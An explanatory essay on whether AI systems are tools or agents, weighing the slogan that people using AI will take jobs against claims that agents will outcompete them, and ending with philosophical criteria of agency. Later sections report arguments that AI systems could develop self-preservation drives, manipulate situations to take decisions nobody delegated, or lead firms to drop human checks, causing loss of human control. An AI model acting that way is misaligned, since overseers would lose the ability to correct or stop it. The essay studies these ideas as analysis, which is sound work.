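# Whether AI Systems Are Tools or Agents, and What This Means for Competition with Humans

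## The claim, the reply and the terms they use

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a tool or an agent. A tool is something a person uses for their own purpose, as a carpenter uses a saw. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, though accounts differ on what else it needs. The disagreement matters for competition between humans and machines. A carpenter with a power saw competes with one who has a handsaw, but the saw itself does not compete with carpenters. An agent might compete with people directly.

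The tool-user claim is that humans using newer tools outcompete humans using older ones, and that AI, like the saw, is a tool that does not itself outcompete humans. The agency reply is that modern AI systems, especially those that run on the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, show enough agency to compete in their own right, so the comparison with earlier tools fails. Most people encounter the dispute in advice about jobs, but a version of the tool-user claim also appears in debates about whether AI endangers humanity.

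### The tool-user claim

Richard Baldwin, an economist at the Geneva Graduate Institute, gave the claim its popular form at the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in 2023, when he said, "AI won't take your job, it's somebody using AI that will take your job." He compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes the work easier but still needs someone to operate it. Baldwin was not sure whether he had coined the phrase, according to Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024). He expected average workers in particular to benefit. His example was a nurse who becomes more capable with a medical AI tool, as Mok reported in *It's not AI that is going to take your job*.

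A similar phrase predates Baldwin's remark by more than five years. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told a meeting of the Radiological Society of North America on 27 November 2017 that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". He was answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said in 2016 that machines would do better than radiologists within five years. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017), Langlotz compared AI to an autopilot, which handles the monotonous stretches of a flight, while a pilot takes the controls when it should not fly alone. He later told Christine Book (2024) that the line began as one of his tweets. Baldwin may well have arrived at it independently.

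Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, turned the idea into advice for managers. The full title of his article, *AI Won't Replace Humans* (Lakhani, 2023), adds that humans with AI will replace humans without it. Harvard Business Review published it on 4 August 2023, according to a repost by Climateer Investing (2024). Lakhani argued that AI would cut the cost of cognition as the internet had cut the cost of transmitting information, and that businesses should therefore train all their employees to use it, not only the technical staff.

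Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, has repeated the claim more often than anyone, and his wording has softened. The Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025) records him saying in May 2025 that it was "unquestionable" that people would lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI, not to an AI. At Stanford in April 2026, he said only that it was "unlikely most people will lose a job to AI". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI* (Angelo, 2026) contrasts this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Huang concluded that everybody should use AI. His company sells the processors that much of this AI runs on, which is a reason to ask for evidence beyond his word.

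The claim depends on two conditions, and only one of them is obvious from the slogan. Let *H* be the value of what a person produces alone, *A* the value of what an AI system produces alone, and *HA* the value of what a person with AI produces, each after subtracting its cost. Here, "a person with AI" means a human and a system working on one task, where the human can accept, change or reject what the system produces. The colleague with AI has an edge only if *HA* is greater than *H*. The employer has a reason to keep that colleague only if *HA* is also greater than *A*. Nobody has to check the second condition for a power drill, because a drill can't make holes on its own. Baldwin assumes in his analogy that *HA* is greater than *A* for AI too.

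### The agency reply

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, said on the American television programme *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", and described it as the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that the owner of a knife decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, whereas AI is a knife that can decide this by itself (transcript in Digital Watch Observatory, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He expects such systems to take many human jobs. He asked his audience to compare a human financial consultant, whose life story a client can sympathise with, and an AI consultant that has no story but gives better advice. He implied that most clients would follow the AI's advice.

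Harari also told the legend of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his northern enemies and lost the country to them. He said people understand that a mercenary has a mind of his own but fail to see the same danger in AI. The comparison holds only if AI systems have aims besides the ones people give them, which his critics deny.

One of those critics is Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, who answered the *Daily Show* remark in August 2025 in *AI is not an agent*. She distinguishes three ways of describing AI, as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool. She places Harari among those who see a competitor and rejects his view. She also rejects talk of "collaboration" between humans and machines, because collaborators must be capable of comparable forms of intentional action and responsibility. She defines an agent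 as something that acts with forethought (it looks ahead to the results of its actions), intentionality (it forms intentions), self-reactiveness (it corrects its own conduct as it goes) and self-reflexivity (it can examine its own thinking and motives). She writes that machines are currently not capable of these.

Margaryan offers no test for the four features, and a reader who watches a program revise its own plan may wonder which one it lacks. She also argues that AI "should remain firmly under human control". Someone can accept that recommendation and still think AI systems are agents; it would be more urgent if they were. Her strongest point against Harari concerns power. She argues that when machines seem to take agency from people, it actually passes to those who design and control the machines. On that view, workers can lose out badly to AI without AI being a competitor.

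Harys Dalvi (2025), in the personal essay *Someone using AI won't take your job. AI will*, applies the agency reply to the job market. He argues that skill with AI gives a worker no lasting protection, because everyone can buy the same systems and ask those systems how to use them better. He also argues that if code becomes cheap, companies will want more of it, but agents will write the extra code. He concedes that the AI of May 2025 "lacks agency" and often needs human input, but he expects developers to remove those flaws. He makes a forecast about *A*, the value of what AI produces alone, but offers no measurements.

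### From language model to language-model agent

A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words represented as numbers. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model contains a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set them by running the model on vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the token that came next in the text receives a higher probability. Langlotz described this to Book as a game in which the computer hides a word and tries to predict it.

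That procedure rewards a good continuation, whether or not it accomplishes anything. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for results. The developers give the model a task and let it produce a whole attempt, perhaps thousands of tokens long. A grader, which may be a person, another model or an automatic check, gives the attempt a score *R*. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable, aiming to raise the average *R* across the model's attempts. Nobody has to specify the steps. If the score depends only on whether a piece of software works, the model may learn a method that no person demonstrated, although people still chose the task and the scoring.

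Even after such training, a language model on its own only produces text. A language-model agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions and base its next step on the results. The software gives the model a list of commands, carries out any that appear in its output, and adds the results to the text the model processes next. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the work is finished. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during this process, so Harari's statement at Davos that AI can "learn and change by itself" fits it only loosely. The model's output changes as the record of earlier attempts grows within a task, but the developers carry out the training. Huang, quoted in BizTech (2025), defines agentic AI as AI that "has agency", which he explains as understanding context, reasoning about a problem, planning and using tools. Margaryan would not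 accept this list of abilities as a definition of agency.

Suppose an online shop charges customers full price even when they enter a valid discount code. A programmer using a chatbot guesses which file contains the fault, copies it into the chat and asks what is wrong. The chatbot's answer includes a corrected version. The programmer pastes it in, runs the shop's tests, sees one fail and copies the error message into the chat. After two more rounds the tests pass, and the programmer publishes the fix.

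The programmer gives a language-model agent one instruction, to find out why the shop ignores discount codes and fix it. The model first outputs a command to search the code for "discount", and the software runs the search and returns eleven files. The model then issues commands to open three of the files, create a small test that reproduces the fault, change two lines and run all the tests. One test fails, so the model issues commands to undo a change, edit a different file and run the tests again. When they pass, the model produces a summary and the loop ends. Huang described the general pattern at the Milken Institute (2026): a user tells the computer what they want, and the computer works out a plan and uses whatever programs the plan needs.

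| Choice | With a chatbot | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fault is worth fixing | Person | Person |
| Where to look for the cause | Person | Model |
| What change to write | Model, unless the person edits it | Model |
| Whether to apply the change and test it | Person | Model, within permissions that the person set |
| What to do after a failed test | Person | Model |
| When the work is finished | Person | Model |
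| Whether to publish the repair | Person | Person, unless the permissions cover publishing |

In the table, "choice" means only that the model's output determined what happened next. By that definition, four of the seven choices pass from the person to the model, while a power drill takes over none of them. The programmer still set the goal, however, and a defender of the tool-user claim can fairly point out that the programmer also made the final decision.

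### How AI experts divide

Researchers in the field are similarly divided. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. They rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, 37% agreed that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems.

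Field found that people who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risk and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe, which is the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. Both views are clusters of correlated answers, and Field did not sort the respondents into two camps. He counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The average rating for the tool statement was 3.06, almost exactly the midpoint.

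Respondents who were familiar with AI safety research were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", 29% agreed with the tool statement, compared with 41% of the rest. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism about risk may come from unfamiliarity with the literature, but it is just as possible that people who are already worried have more reason to read it. The survey cannot establish which explanation is right. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and he notes that those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, and their reported averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were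 about seven of them.

The survey's wording limits what it can show about competition more than its numbers do. Field asked about future systems and catastrophe, and none of the nine statements mentions jobs. The tool statement also joins two ideas, being a tool and having no goals, so a respondent who thought a system could have goals and still serve its user had no good way to answer.

### Agency and the value of the user

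The tool-user claim and the agency reply both conflate whether the system is an agent with whether the person using it still improves the result. Huang separates these questions in his remarks. In October 2025 he told an audience in Washington that Excel and web browsers are tools because people use them, but "AI is not a tool. AI is work" (transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, 2025). At the same event he told an interviewer that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, as TechRadar's *You’re not going to lose your job to AI* (2025) reports. The two remarks are compatible because a system can do work that once took an employee, and an employee who directs it can still get more from it than it would produce alone.

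Harari holds a similar combination of views. He calls AI an agent, yet he conceded at Davos that humans "still think better" for now and need their critical judgement. The calculator shows the opposite combination, because nobody thinks it pursues goals, yet it removed the advantage of a human skill. Michael Milken, the financier who interviewed Huang in May 2025, recalled that working out bond yields in his head gave him a substantial advantage in the 1960s, until the calculator took it away.

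*Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019) opens with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Langlotz has little patience with the question of agency and argues from performance instead. Stanford DBDS's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post* quotes him as saying, "A human plus a machine is better than either one alone." This means that *HA* exceeds both *H* and *A*, which may hold for one task and fail for another. However agency is defined, a hospital that wants to know whether it holds for chest X-rays has to compare the errors and costs of radiologists alone, radiologists with the software, and the software alone, and repeat the comparison when the software changes.

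## Arguments about whether people with tools can keep up with autonomous systems

A hospital can measure whether radiologists improve on its current software, but not whether they will improve on software that nobody has built yet. Predicting whether people with tools will keep up therefore requires reasoning from what tools and agents are good for in general. Writers have mostly argued the question in essays and online comments, and few have offered measurements. They disagree about whether *HA*, the value of what a person with AI produces, will stay above *A*, the value of what the AI produces alone, as *A* rises.

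### Humans with the best available tools

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human-level capability is a moving target. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) She thinks advanced AI systems should be compared with humans who have state-of-the-art AI and other tools, and that comparisons with unaided humans are misleading. For example, an agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If people keep getting a tool version of each new capability, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead on important tasks.

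Grace argues that if agents are only slightly better than people with tools, they gain power more slowly, and governments can more easily resist the change, for example by subsidising human involvement. She does not claim that people with tools would win. Her argument offers some reassurance about extinction but less about jobs, because an employer may replace an accountant for an advantage of a few per cent.

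She grants agents three advantages over a person with tools, each of which matters for different kinds of work. One is that developers may be unable to train a system for some capabilities without producing an agent, so an equivalent tool might not exist. This would matter most where the skill lies in acting, as in steering a car through traffic, and least where the system can hand over a finished product, such as a translation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, argues that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because systems behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

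An agent can also choose every step to serve the final goal, whereas a tool that does one part of a job has no information about the rest. If an engineer asks a program for the cheapest beam that will hold up a roof, the program can't allow for the floor that the client wants to add next year unless the engineer remembers to mention it. The agent's advantage grows with the number of steps and with how much they depend on each other, and it has no advantage at a simple task like converting pounds into dollars. Grace leaves open whether this advantage, or the possible lack of an equivalent tool, will matter much.

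Grace is more definite about the interface between person and tool. Someone who can multiply large numbers in their head does it more often than someone who has to fetch a calculator, and an agent with a built-in capability has the same advantage. This convenience matters for brief, fast and unimportant tasks. Quick mental arithmetic helps people buy cheaper groceries, but it doesn't make them much better at choosing a mortgage, because they have time to get the calculator out. Grace concludes that agents might be well ahead at rapid interaction with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, while people with tools do most of the large, one-off work, such as advanced science. This division is only partly reassuring, because some fast-changing situations are also important, such as a cyberattack in which a company has to decide quickly and correctly.

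Trust gives people another advantage. Grace points out that employers do not understand AI systems well enough to know what those systems value or how they will behave. Even a system that does the work well is risky to rely on, because nobody can confirm that it will continue to do so. She also notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

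How far an agent can pull ahead also depends on what she calls headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and no designer can make a fork twice as good as today's. But there is plenty of headroom wherever thinking time is the bottleneck and doing a task twice as fast is twice as valuable. Contests also have a kind of headroom, because the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's. Advertising, litigation and trading are contests, so limited headroom protects people least in the parts of the economy where they compete most directly.

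### Intelligence without agency

Grace's argument requires that tool versions of new capabilities exist. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a reason to expect them in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), where he compares intelligence to physical strength. He is far weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he would be stronger than her. He therefore treats strength as a property of the driver and forklift together, and suggests treating intelligence the same way.

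The forklift in Barak's comparison is the language model produced by training on text. Developers spend most of their computing power training it to predict the next token, and a great many problems can be written as text to continue. Such a model can be very good at solving problems without pursuing any goal. An agent built on it is the same model with a small amount of further training and instructions. In the comments under his essay, Barak estimated that the model accounts for 99.9% of the computing power for systems like GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT. He infers that many agents with similar underlying models and competing aims are a more likely future than a single dominant agent. He adds that a future with many agents might not be safer.

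The 99.9% figure describes models of that period, and it falls when developers do more reinforcement learning. It also measures computing power, which is a poor guide to who wins a competition. A forklift makes any driver strong, and in the same way, a person and an AI agent that use the same model both gain its abilities. The outcome then depends on which of them does the rest of the work better. Barak does not try to settle that question in his essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that a text predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do so. Barak agreed that agents would be useful. He said he was not arguing that humans must always stay in the loop, or that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

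The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for people with tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the thesis of an earlier essay that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that organisations, laws and habits limit how fast deployment can go, even when models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human ability is not fixed by biology, because people are capable through their mastery of tools, including AI. An advance in AI can therefore make people more capable as well as AI systems.

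Narayanan and Kapoor support their view that people with tools can keep up with two predictions. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah did not select for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that his objection relies on the biological idea of ability that they reject. They argue that in forecasting, unlike in chess, extra computation has little left to improve, and a trained team with simple tools can reach almost all the accuracy that is possible. Forecasting tournaments can test this claim if the human teams have their tools. The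 prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, so a system that outdid people at ordinary persuasion would not refute it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. On that view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions and says little about the technology itself. The objection is fair, because a hospital could take ten years to buy a system even if its doctors add nothing to it. But the delay still matters to those doctors, since one with ten years left to work could retire before the system arrives.

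Defenders of the tool-user claim can also argue that *HA* should never be lower than *A*, because a person with AI can always accept what the system produces. This holds only if accepting the output takes no time or money and the person never makes it worse. Otherwise, *HA* can fall below *A*, either because the person's time or wages outweigh what they add or because they overrule the system when it is right. The case for agents depends largely on the first of these problems.

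### Why agents might pull ahead

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "tool AI" in 2011 and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky thought that tool AI would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, and that it should be the default picture of advanced AI.

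Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools of this kind will lose to agents twice over, on economics and on intelligence. The economic argument starts from what customers want. They do not want good advice about a route; they want to arrive without driving. It then appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If a person takes a share *s* of the total time, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

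1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

The result stays below 1/*s* however large *k* becomes. In Branwen's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

As the software gets faster, removing that person would also speed up the process by a larger factor, even though the person works at the same pace. At the start, removing them would double the speed. Once the software is ten times faster, the whole process runs only 1.8 times faster than before, and removing the person would make it eleven times faster again. At that point, Branwen argues, a firm may prefer a system that is worse than the person in many respects but much faster.

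The formula also shows where Grace and Branwen agree. If an analyst spends one day checking a project that takes another 99 days, the check takes 1% of the total time, and few clients would drop it to save a day. This is Grace's point about large tasks. But if software does the 99 days of work in one day, the same check takes half the total time. Human checks on large tasks remain a small share of the time only if something other than thinking makes the tasks long, such as waiting for patients to recover in a clinical trial. Grace anticipates this when she imagines science becoming lightning fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she says medicine is not one of them.

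Amdahl's law doesn't measure the value of speed or account for mistakes. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily when its automated trading went wrong, and explains that firms in this business can't maintain enough human supervision to catch such faults in time. The example supports both sides of the argument, because competition led to the removal of human supervisors and their absence was expensive. He concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

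Langlotz compared AI to an autopilot that still needs a pilot for the hard parts. Branwen says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and he doubts that the pilot makes a flight safer overall. Accident records alone cannot settle this, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. It is harder to dismiss his worry that people who only supervise get out of practice, as drivers who follow satellite navigation do, and eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

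The argument about intelligence is less familiar. It starts by reversing the logic that favours people with AI. An agent can always just give an answer instead of acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen argues that it will usually be better, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which a material melts, to within one thousandth. It needs about 1,000 readings if it takes them at random points, but only about ten if it takes each one in the middle of the remaining range, which halves the uncertainty each time. In general, the number of readings falls from around 1/*ε* to around log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the error the user will tolerate.

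His best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players. Then it played against itself, explored positions that never appear in human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Another example is a robot arm learning to grip an object. If engineers record thousands of random arm movements, probably none of them will grip the object, so a program trained only on the recordings has no successful grip to learn from. A program that tries its best guess and then improves on it can learn to grip the object.

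A defender of tools can accept all of this, because most of the gains come during training. After playing millions of games, AlphaGo can display its recommended move and let a person place the stone, which makes it a very strong tool by Karnofsky's definition. Many of Branwen's other examples concern programs that decide which part of an image to process or which data to train on, which is very different from running a company. But his argument applies directly when a system has to act during the job itself, for instance by running an experiment and using the result to choose the next one. Barak doubts that learning through action can replace prediction on fixed data at the largest scale, because trillions of training steps leave no time to wait for a reward after each one. Branwen also lists a prominent dissenter on the economics, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would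 prevail despite the benefits of agency.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, adds that a tool might bring about its own replacement. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control, such as money, energy and influence, those resources include the AI itself, which is a particularly effective one. For almost any goal, a capable enough planner would therefore find that the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

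Critics replied in the comments that tools do what the user asks and then stop. Google Maps, for example, does not answer a question about Tunbridge Wells with directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still make it an agent. He also conceded that he was sure of this only in a toy example, and that the real question was how far the example generalises. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* defends a design that separates searching for an answer from presenting it, so that the program does not choose its words for their effect on the reader. It also acknowledges that defining the distinction more precisely reduces confidence in the prediction that nearly all powerful systems will be tools.

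An everyday version of Armstrong's argument doesn't involve a superhuman planner. A manager who asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to answer 5,000 emails a week may well be told to set up a language-model agent, and that may be good advice. One commenter asked Armstrong how anyone would stop people from making a tool slightly more of an agent each time it seemed sensible, and none of the defenders of tools has a technical answer.

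Kokotajlo grants that tools can improve people a great deal, but objects that AI agents can use the same tools and by default will. Unless a law reserves the best tools for humans, each new tool strengthens both sides and gives the people who use it no lasting lead. He observes that breeding and horseshoes improved the horse, but the car still replaced it. He thinks something similar has happened in chess, where people who overrule the program now usually make things worse. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) extends the point to people who connect AI directly to their brains. Since the AI improves and the brain does not, the human part eventually becomes the bottleneck.

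Unlike horses, people can buy cars, vote, and own shares in a car factory, so Kokotajlo's analogy supports a weaker conclusion about humanity than he needs. It may apply better to employees, because an employer could replace workers with AI as riders replaced horses with cars, and lose nothing by the change. People reassured that someone using AI will take their job still don't know whether they will be the one using AI or the one replaced.

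### Who counts as "someone using AI"

Suppose ten people answer calls for an insurance company, and AI ends most or all of their jobs. This can happen in several ways.

| What happens | Who uses the AI | Jobs left | Would skill with AI have helped the ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker with AI does the work of ten | A colleague | One | Only the one who stays |
| The owner installs an agent that answers the calls | The owner | None | No |
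| Customers ask their own AI systems and stop calling | The customers | None | No |

In every row, someone using AI took the jobs. If that someone can be the owner, the tool-user claim is true of almost any automation, including machines that nobody would call an opportunity for the workers they replaced. Read this way, the claim offers workers no reassurance, and only a system that no one owned or used could refute it. The claim is informative only if the user has to be another worker in the same job. It is then a prediction that companies will follow the first row, and employment data can show whether they do.

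Even in the first row, people who learn to use AI can still lose their jobs. If each of the ten becomes five times as productive and customers want twice as many calls answered, the company needs 10 × 2 ÷ 5 = 4 people. The other six lose their jobs, even if all ten are excellent at using AI and each adds something that the system lacks, so that *HA* is greater than both *H* and *A*. Whether people lose their jobs depends on demand, which the slogan leaves out.

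It is also unclear whether a chief executive who defers to AI counts as its user. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives deferring to AI on most of the big decisions in running a company. Such an executive uses AI in that she owns the account and signs the documents, but her judgement may not improve the result. If it doesn't, *HA* is no greater than *A*, and she keeps her position because of law or ownership, neither of which protects a call-centre worker in the same situation.

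In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects most human work to become specifying and controlling what AI systems do. He thinks AI will decimate some professions and augment most jobs. This forecast about where people will still add value could be right even if every system involved is an agent. Milken's calculator displaced a human skill although it was not an agent, while video game opponents pursue the player with some persistence and have not displaced any workers. A language-model agent that repairs a shop's discount codes displaces a programmer only if the shop would otherwise have paid one.

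### From losing a competition to losing control

Some writers fear that people could lose control of the future as well as their jobs. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Grace wrote with two colleagues in 2024, starts with driving. Having a human driver may soon be a disadvantage and therefore rare, and the same could happen wherever people use judgement. In this scenario, AI systems become much better at making decisions, so people hand them most of the decisions in which competence matters. The systems can also manipulate situations well enough to take decisions that nobody gave them. Humans then lose control of the future, and it turns out badly by human standards. The systems need not be wiser than people, since being cheaper or faster could be enough.

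The argument includes two ways that decisions could pass from people to AI systems, and only one requires the systems to have aims of their own. People can give decisions away to a system with no goals, as drivers do when they follow directions without looking at the map. A system that takes decisions nobody offered, however, must be acting towards some result that its users did not choose. Proving that AI systems are mere tools would therefore address only the second worry.

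A main counterargument from AI Impacts is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will. A spam filter, for example, makes thousands of decisions a day without taking power from its owner. This is a good answer to the idea that control depends on who makes most of the decisions. It depends instead on which decisions the software makes and whether the owner can judge the results and take the decisions back, as the owner of a spam filter can.

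Someone who owns a more capable AI system might still be unable to tell whether it can be trusted with control. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted by AI Impacts, compares this to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has the legal right to choose among the many applicants, but interviews and trial periods cannot reveal which of them will still be honest once they run the company.

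Grace gives another reason for doubt, which is that the gains from an AI system's work go to its owner. A system that receives no wages and has no legal right to own property does not get richer by outcompeting people, so it does not steadily accumulate power as a successful human competitor might. She allows that it could gain influence in smaller ways, such as by writing advertisements that are effective but also serve some aim of its own. But in her account, the workers' loss is at first other people's gain, which is close to Margaryan's argument against Harari.

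*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that companies and nations are racing to build superhuman AI because each hopes to hold the power it brings, and that they would probably have to leave its management to AI systems. It also claims that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence, but the argument about racing does not depend on that claim. If a firm that checks its system's decisions is slower than a rival that doesn't, then by Branwen's arithmetic it has a reason to drop the checks, even when its managers would rather keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think people can control AI systems without first making the systems' aims match their own, and that doing so is not particularly hard.

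Neither side needs a person to approve every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes control as a property of the whole arrangement, which can include limited permissions, automatic monitoring and tested emergency procedures. The people responsible must have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the system. A manager who approves decisions she cannot evaluate lacks that information. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to provide essential services without it. Competition for jobs affects control directly in such cases, because a hospital that has dismissed everyone who could draw up a rota by hand will hesitate to switch off the software that does it.

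## Goals, reasons and interpretation as criteria of agency

People who fear that AI systems will take decisions nobody delegated to them assume that those systems can act towards a result. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. Margaryan lists four features an agent must have but offers no way to check for them. Other accounts offer a check, based on what causes a system's behaviour, how well an observer can predict it, or how the system learned it. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact about a language-model agent and still disagree about whether it counts as an agent.

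### Reasons as causes

Philosophers usually start from the standard theory of action, which combines ideas from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's article *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). In Davidson's example, a man arriving home flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one event. He intentionally turns on the light but does not intentionally alert the prowler. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the prowler is also something he does.

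For Anscombe, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. A man who flips a light switch can answer that he wanted to see. If he had stumbled against the switch, he could only explain what happened to him. Davidson added that the reason, which consists of a desire for light and a belief that the switch will provide it, has to cause the action. Someone may have two good reasons to leave a party and leave because of only one of them, and Davidson thought that only causation could explain which reason the person acted on. Anscombe did not think reasons were causes, so she would have rejected the causal part of the theory, even though it is now named after her.

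The reason also has to cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to get rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers have never agreed on how to rule out such cases.

A language-model agent seems to pass Anscombe's test. Before it changes the code that handles discounts, it may write that a software test failed because a date was wrongly formatted. Davidson's condition is harder to check, because the sentence might accompany the change without causing it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer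 is correct. Some models did better after training on nonsensical reasoning.

Researchers can test for causes more directly by altering a model's internal states. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased a model's information about whether words were singular or plural, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This shows that the information helped cause the model's choice of verb forms, but such information is very different from a reason for doing something.

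### Guided movement

The standard theory fits people better than spiders, which move with a purpose but probably do not have reasons. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it happens, regardless of what came before. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the controls but still guides the car, because the driver would correct it if it went wrong. A spider guides its legs when it walks. If a boy moves them with strings, the spider is not acting, even though the legs may move in the same pattern.

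Under a guidance criterion, very simple systems can be agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, discuss a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. Their mechanical example is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are.

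Frankfurt's criterion is less helpful with machines because it depends on who guides the behavior. A person's pupils adjust to the light, but a mechanism in the eye guides them, not the person. A thermostat is almost entirely mechanism, so there is no larger creature to contrast the mechanism with. A similar difficulty arises when a language-model agent repairs code. Only the model can choose what to try next, but it depends on the surrounding software to run tests and detect failures. If anything guides the repair, it is the combination of the two.

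### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. Someone can predict a chess program's moves by calculating the computer's electrical state, which he called the physical stance, or by reading its code, which he called the design stance, but both methods are far too slow during a game. A human opponent instead assumes that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

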